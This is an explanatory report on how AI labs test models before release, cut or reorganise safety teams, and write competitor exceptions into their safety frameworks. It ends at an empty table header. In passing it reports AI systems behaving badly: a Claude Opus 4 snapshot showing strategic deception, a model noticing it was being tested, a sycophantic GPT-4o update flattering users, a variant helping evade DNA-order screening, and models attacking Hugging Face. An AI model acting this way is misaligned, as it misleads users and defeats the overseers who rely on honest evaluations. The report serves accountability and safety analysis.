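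Short testing periods also leave too little time for expensive tests. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, which means training a model further on, say, biology data to find out how much it could help a determined person make a weapon. These tests need custom datasets, more training and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released in early 2025, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model. OpenAI replied that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it follows best practices and discloses its methods.

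Testing unfinished checkpoints saves time, but a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but checkpoints sometimes differ more than that. In 2025, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later reported that the released model schemed significantly less than that snapshot. Further training had improved the model, but later training can also introduce faults that early tests could not have caught.

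Even small differences between checkpoints can matter. When OpenAI changed some of the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Variation of that size is harmless if a model is far from a danger threshold, but it could decide which safeguards the lab applies if the model is just below one.

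### Which tests automation speeds up

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This argument works well for many of the tests in the o3 system card. OpenAI checks whether o3 refuses harmful requests by giving it a fixed set of prompts and having another program grade the answers. Its tests of factual accuracy include a set of 4,000 questions with short answers, and GPT-4o grades the answers in one of its tests for bias. A lab with enough chips can repeat such tests on every new checkpoint, using more compute instead of more time. This also reduces the risk of testing the wrong checkpoint.

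The argument is weaker for tests that depend on people. For o3, outside testers wrote conversations that included images and judged which model's answer was least safe. OpenAI also used a collection of human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). It can rerun these automatically, but people need time to write new ones. Tests that involve fine-tuning need data and a training run before grading can start, and the length of a trial with human volunteers depends on how long they take to finish.

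Automated testing has spread since then. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted how often its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses AI attackers to look for new jailbreaks, which used to be mostly a job for people.

Outside testers can be quick too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI had given it one variant without the classifiers that normally screen biology requests. When SecureBio asked this variant to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, it refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier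 OpenAI models had refused all of them at this stage. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. With the normal safeguards on, the system had blocked these requests throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of protection. SecureBio found the fault and checked OpenAI's fix in less than three weeks.

SecureBio already had a test for that problem. A quick automated run is much less useful when nobody has written a test for the fault, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

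### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, validated anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and data from a small share of users who had been given it suggested that they liked it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

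The usage data was poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. It then used other users' reactions to decide whether the update was good. Because people often like flattery, excessive flattery can help a model pass such a test.

More time might have helped the testers turn their impression into a measurement, but they also needed the authority to stop the launch. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence isn't numerical. (In September 2026 it did shelve a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests.)

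### Safety reports that came late or never

If a lab publishes its test results long after a launch, the public cannot tell in the meantime whether it tested the model thoroughly. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and its system card on 8 August, 87 days later. In July, readers had no system card against which to check the Washington Post's account.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental, although by then anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the lack of one. An adviser to xAI had said in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no other evidence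 of this at the time.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found in its own tests that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so its figure calls for some caution, but OpenAI had published no system card to compare it with.

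A report that comes out on time may still be unfinished. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card with the model on 3 September 2026. Six days later it added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. OpenAI lists these changes in a public log, so readers can see what it knew at launch. It was less open about changes to its launch announcement. Fortune had to compare archived copies of the page to find that a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent (how often the model makes things up) and four other figures had changed on launch day.

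### Testing windows in 2026

Outside testing of the leading models is now routine, but the dates of testing are still rarely published. The table covers recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using the testers' own reports where possible and otherwise the summaries in the labs' system cards. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, which tested three of OpenAI's models for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

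| Model | Outside tester and subject | Version tested | Dates of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio, biology | Early variants, then launch candidates, with safeguards on and off | From 26 October; final report 13 November; release 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, hacking | Cyber safeguards off | None in AISI's abstract |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI and Apollo, alignment | Not specified in the card's overview | None in the card's overview |
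| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research, scheming | Not specified in Apollo's list | None in Apollo's list |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR, AI research ability | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | None in the summary |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | METR, AI research ability | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | None in the summary |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI, hacking | Not specified in Anthropic's summary | None in the summary |

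AISI also tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* describes the testing period as brief but doesn't give its length in days, and a software review is a weak source for this claim.

Testers can also decide that they have too little evidence to judge a model. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret, and Apollo expected that the further experiments it needed would take significant time. Anthropic released the model without those experiments. Apollo's decision is more informative than a hurried pass would have been, but only because both organisations published it.

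### Working out a window from published dates

An outsider can calculate the testing time for GPT-6.2 Astra from four dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October, and OpenAI released the model 22 days later, on 17 November. But SecureBio did not receive the updated launch candidates until 6 November, 11 days before release, and it delivered its final report on 13 November. It therefore had a week to test something close to the product, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report. The testing could fairly be described as lasting either three weeks or one week.

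For o3, counting from the announcement overstates the time available to test the released version. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, 117 days before the release. But the model it released in April was a different version from the one it had shown in December, and METR's work on the later checkpoints took 15 days.

Published dates can also mislead. On its safety website, OpenAI dates the o3 system card 1 March 2024, more than a year before the date on the PDF. Apollo lists its GPT-4o assessment under 8 August 2024, the day the system card came out, and mistaking that for the launch date would add almost three months to the testing window. AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model came out, and the publication date doesn't show whether the tests began before or after the release.

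The number of days also doesn't measure the amount of testing. Two people with limited access for a month may do less testing than twenty people with full access for a week. For risks inside the lab, the time for testing ends when staff start using the model. OpenAI now requires GPT-6 Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use. To judge whether those tests came in time, an outsider would need to know when internal use began, as well as the dates SecureBio published.

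## Safety staff at OpenAI and other labs: closures, departures and headcounts

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and has since closed at least two more teams that worked on preparing for advanced AI. Several of its most senior safety staff left in 2026. The company says other teams are continuing the work. Outsiders can confirm most of the closures and departures, but they can't count the people who do safety work at OpenAI or its rivals.

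### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that the number of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he did not think the departures were coordinated, and described the people who left as "individually giving up".

Kokotajlo made this estimate from outside the company, although he still had friends there who worked on AGI safety. The public record supports much of it. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May. If that number and Kokotajlo's 16 are both right, at least nine people left the company or stopped doing this work in about three months.

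The estimate covers only AGI safety, so it leaves out the people who worked on the safety of the version of ChatGPT then in use. OpenAI could have hired enough of them over the same months for its total safety staff to grow. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no headcount.

### Teams closed since Superalignment

| Team | Reported closure | Known size | What happened to the staff or work |
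|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not published | Members joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 7 | Members joined other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness (OpenAI denies closing it) | End of July 2026 | Not published | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). When he resigned in October 2024, he announced that the team would close. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI said it fully supported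 his move to independent research. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him soon left too, and told colleagues that the team's closure was part of the reason.

Mission Alignment is harder to classify. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of its closure, describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission. (The columnist discloses that a partner works at Anthropic.) Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI describing the purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more like safety research. If the first description is right, OpenAI may have lost little safety work by closing the team. OpenAI confirmed that all the members had new roles, but Achiam had held his for only about five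 months when he announced that he was leaving the company.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). A spokesperson then denied that the team had been disbanded, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). But the newspaper and the company largely agree about the new arrangement. Different senior researchers now lead the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin argues that no single team now looks at all these risks together. That would matter most for risks that span more than one area, such as a model that uses its hacking skills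 to interfere with its own training.

### Who oversees safety at OpenAI

The researchers who lead these areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain took over when Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026, at first as interim head of safety systems. According to Zeff in Wired, Jain reports to Mia Glaese, whose job as vice president of research had just grown to include safety. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

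The chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety staff should be part of model development, with an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. This is reasonable, since a safety team that joins late may find the launch date already fixed, as the GPT-4o cases showed. But the new structure also sends disputes between safety and capability research to Glaese, who is responsible for both and may have to choose between them under pressure to ship.

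Three other bodies have oversight roles: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In 2025 OpenAI said it had consolidated its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left in July 2026, the same month Heidecke and Achiam announced their departures. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year in the job. These exits were part of a wider turnover before OpenAI's planned IPO. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said insiders saw the turnover as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. A departure is therefore weak evidence about safety unless the person explains why they left.

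### How to tell whether the work moved

OpenAI's account of these closures is plausible. Even Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But reassigning staff doesn't mean that their old work continues. If seven people move to other teams and each spends 30 percent of their time on their former projects, the company keeps all seven employees, but those projects get the equivalent of about two full-time staff.

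OpenAI could show that the closed team's work had moved by publishing a list of its projects, with who owns each one now, the staff time and compute each project received before and after the closure, and what it has produced since. OpenAI should also list the projects it dropped, because there may have been good reasons to end some of them. For Preparedness, the useful evidence would be a single risk assessment covering all the subjects, naming the person who signed it and had the power to stop a release. No such before-and-after account is public for any of the three teams.

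The definition of safety work matters here too. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as quoted by Tech Brew. If safety-adjacent projects were included, almost any transfer would count as continuing safety work.

### Safety staff and the launch calendar

Chen's memo to staff is the best evidence that launches affect how OpenAI organises its safety work. He wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He gave this as the reason for OpenAI's growing problems with coordination. The memo doesn't mention moving anyone from long-term research to launches, but more launches a year mean that staff have more tests to run and system cards to write.

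David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account is strong evidence because he saw so many launches from the inside, though he describes a culture and gives no figures for staff time.

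The evidence is weaker for the "code red" of December 2025, although it looks like a more direct case of product work displacing safety work. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. According to press accounts of his memo, the delayed products included advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. The accounts don't establish that any safety researchers were transferred, and only internal staffing records would settle whether any were.

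### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's record looks the worst partly because former staff and reporters have documented it thoroughly. The evidence about the other labs is thinner and covers such different things that it can't support a ranking.

Some of the people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, including Leike and Schulman in 2024. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) mentions several former OpenAI employees who had made the same move. These moves reduce OpenAI's headcount but not the field's. Anthropic has lost safety leaders too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter in February 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards urgent work, a change that a headcount would not show.

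The available evidence on Google DeepMind is about working conditions. Safety researchers there report difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, according to a January 2026 study of the labs' publications. This account is second-hand and comes from the author's acquaintances.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so one resignation would have cut it by at least a third. Meta cut jobs in October 2025 in the group that reviews its products for privacy and other risks, and said that automated checks would replace some of the manual ones. Those reviewers did a very different job from the researchers in Kokotajlo's count, so it would be a mistake to count the two losses together.

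### Profiles, job advertisements and author lists

The most obvious way for outsiders to count safety staff is to use staff profiles. When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) used his LinkedIn profile and the author lists of OpenAI's blog posts to describe his job. He said he had led safety work for both product launches and speculative long-term AI systems. A count of profiles would include him as one safety employee, but it couldn't show how he divided his time between the two, which is what matters for the competition between launches and research.

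Employees' profiles can reveal moves inside a company that a list of departures would miss. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's profile began to describe him as OpenAI's former head of preparedness. He was still at the company but had become an intern on a team working on health care.

Job advertisements show what a lab wants to hire for, but they are easily misread. One advertisement can lead to five hires or none, and a lab that keeps losing people will advertise more than one that retains them. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000, which is evidence that it was willing to spend money on the role, but also that the role needed filling.

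Author lists at least record finished work, but they may credit the wrong employer. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, had started a position paper on monitoring AI reasoning before they joined the company, and two of them were the paper's lead authors. A count by present employer would have credited OpenAI with work that began elsewhere. Author lists can also miss work. Korbak was METR's technical contact for an investigation into how OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face, and that sort of work may take months without leading to a paper.

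### Counting publications instead of people

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) takes a more systematic approach. It collects 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. It leaves out other companies, partly because they haven't organized their publications as neatly, so it doesn't help readers assess xAI or Meta.

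Google's Gemini 3 Flash model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title rated 45 percent likely to be about safety counts as zero, and one rated 55 percent counts the same as one rated 99 percent. Assuming that each company's safety share changes gradually, the author fitted a curve to it (a piecewise-linear spline regression) and calculated 90 percent confidence intervals.

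The results contradict the labs' reputations. OpenAI's safety share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell clearly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The samples are small for such a conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year. If half of a year's publications are about safety, a rough 90 percent interval for that year alone is 16 to 84 percent for OpenAI, about 30 to 70 percent for Anthropic, with 17 posts a year, and 41 to 59 percent for DeepMind, with 78 papers a year. The fitted curve narrows these ranges by using data from neighbouring years, which is valid only if the share changes gradually. Even then, the companies' intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

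The main problem is that labs publish different kinds of work at different rates, which a bigger sample would not fix. They keep secret most of their research on making leading models more capable, but they can often publish safety work without helping a competitor. If *s* is the share of research staff who work on safety, and *r* is the number of publications per safety researcher divided by the number per other researcher, then the safety share of publications is *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

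| Staff working on safety (*s*) | Relative publication rate (*r*) | Safety share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |

A lab with 20 percent of its researchers in safety can look almost the same as a lab with 40 percent. The measured share can also fall from 56 to 38 percent without anyone changing jobs, if the other researchers start publishing twice as much. The author suggests something similar for Anthropic, where the people behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal.

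The choice of websites also introduces errors. Anthropic publishes many safety papers only on a separate alignment blog, which the study missed. The study's author accepted that a second version should include it. DeepMind's index contains a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. The author still considers DeepMind's share a better reflection of staff time than the other two, because an index of papers is less selective than a company's front page.

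Using a lab's own labels would not be much better. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, lists a tool for stopping AI workloads alongside new protections for teenagers and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, which is labeled "Product". The work behind each post might range from a week to a year.

### Former employees as witnesses

Former staff can supply what these counts leave out, such as which projects stalled and who refused a request. They can also correct a company's account of its own past. Brundage worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it cautiously released GPT-2, an early language model. In March 2025 he accused the company of "rewriting history" in a blog post that discussed the release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

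Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements kept many former employees quiet. Employees who signed promised never to criticise the company, and they could lose their vested shares if they broke that promise or refused to sign. For some, the shares were most of what they owned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, so the public couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. After the terms became public, OpenAI removed the promise from its exit agreements and released most former employees from it.

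This makes it risky to compare the number of critics before and after that date. Suppose 10 people leave over safety in a year. If the agreement keeps nine of them silent, the public hears from one critic. If the agreement is gone and half of them speak, the public hears from five. The increase comes entirely from the change in contracts, since the same number left over safety. For the same reason, the lack of complaints from people who left before 2024 is weak evidence about conditions then.

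Ending the clause did not remove every reason for silence. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations. They deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They have an obvious interest in that account, and they can't directly observe how people inside OpenAI now behave. But if they are right about the fear, outsiders will hear less from current staff at a time when their information would be most useful.

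Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to limit outside auditors. On 16 November 2026 the company announced that assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin work inside it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on discussions with employees. The assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may never count the safety staff, but they will be able to ask some of them what work they have stopped doing.

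## Safety policies rewritten with competitors in mind

A safety framework should stop a lab from launching a dangerous model even when the lab wants to launch it. Since April 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks so that some of their requirements for themselves depend on what their rivals do. They argue that a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

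### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

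A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with haste. When µ is small, the teams' abilities are close, so a team can overtake the others by skipping precautions.

Two labs have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how able it or its rival is. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time, the AI is always safe, and each lab's expected payoff is 0.5. If Lab A cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68 percent and its expected payoff to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54. Lab B's expected payoff falls to 0.32, but it can raise this to 0.42 by cutting its own safety to 0.7. Lab A then has a reason to cut again. The labs stop when both have cut safety to 0.5, where neither gains from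 another change. Each lab's expected payoff is then only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's ability, safety settles at µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower it, and a greater role for ability raises it. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

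| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Role of ability (µ) | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and its safety equals the lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1 and a lab leads by 0.6, its safety is 0.6. If a rival then turns out to be only 0.2 behind, the leader's safety drops to 0.2. A rival's launch can therefore reduce safety work at a lab whose own capabilities have not changed.

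In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now test each other's released models, so the last column is probably more realistic today.

The race model is too simple to estimate real risks. It has one finish line, whereas labs launch several AI systems a year, and it leaves out laws, lawsuits and customers who prefer a safe product. The knowledge that increases danger in the model is about labs' ability, so the model doesn't imply that labs should keep quiet about their precautions.

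### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it could create a kind of threat with no precedent. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

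The competitor clause is an exception to this. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its post announcing the new version. Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in the same area of capability, but only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it is.

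The trigger is wider in the framework than in the post because a rival need only "develop or release" such a system. A model that nobody outside the rival company has used could therefore count. It is hard to see how OpenAI would rigorously confirm what safeguards such a model has.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some kinds of misuse but much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's intentions. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks the same help with a cyberattack, OpenAI's refusals mostly send attackers to the rival. But another lab's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's own less dangerous, and releasing a second one would add to the danger. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, though its condition about overall risk should rule out the second.

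OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous part of the framework. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a reckless launch by another company could make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, and OpenAI would not have to announce anything.

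Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the new version was better organised, and much better on the risks of using misaligned models inside the company. But OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so he thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If he is right, OpenAI may rarely need the clause, because it can lower its safeguards a long way without breaking the framework's ordinary rules.

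### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original promise was much firmer and didn't depend on what anyone else did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

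Until version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", as the company puts it in the current text (2026). It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

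The two lists differ most for the most capable models. Once AI can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry but doesn't guarantee to meet the standard it recommends.

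Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make this argument for their own models, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

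Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The race model predicts the strongest pressure to cut corners in this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In April, it spelled out in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it already had that freedom, which does not commit it to pausing.

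In exchange, Anthropic took on more reporting. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is relatively small, it must justify the decision in the Risk Report. It must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

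These duties are more specific than anything in OpenAI's clause, but they require Anthropic to explain its actions afterward, replacing its earlier promise about what it would do.

### OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and a new model showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the existing framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains new practices but no new framework. It says OpenAI needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one.

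The biggest change is in when safeguards apply. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI concentrated on safeguards before release and required them during development only for Critical models. It now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", and it monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already on the market, so the rule applies well below the Critical threshold. The new requirements are stricter, and OpenAI didn't make them conditional on what its competitors do.

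The order of events is less reassuring, because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It decided on 7 August that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level, and announced the rewrite on 18 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, still under the existing framework. On 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The announcement of the rewrite doesn't mention the competitor clause, so there is no sign that OpenAI has withdrawn it.

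Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would therefore set the standard it had to meet before resuming development. A rewritten framework could fix this by stating the standard in advance, or make it worse by removing the requirement to halt.

OpenAI slowed some of its training that August while its rivals carried on, which the race model would not predict. But it was still thinking about competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an urgent need to prepare for the same capabilities appearing elsewhere.

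### Whether holding out alone helps

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI also wants a collective solution, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the labs together with government measures to set the pace.

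The objection is that a safety promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to be let go, and on this objection a lab needs a binding promise for the same reason.

We can use the race model to help judge between these views. The cases below follow from the model's rules for two labs with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, though Armstrong and colleagues don't work through them.

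| Case | Lab A's safety | Lab B's safety | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
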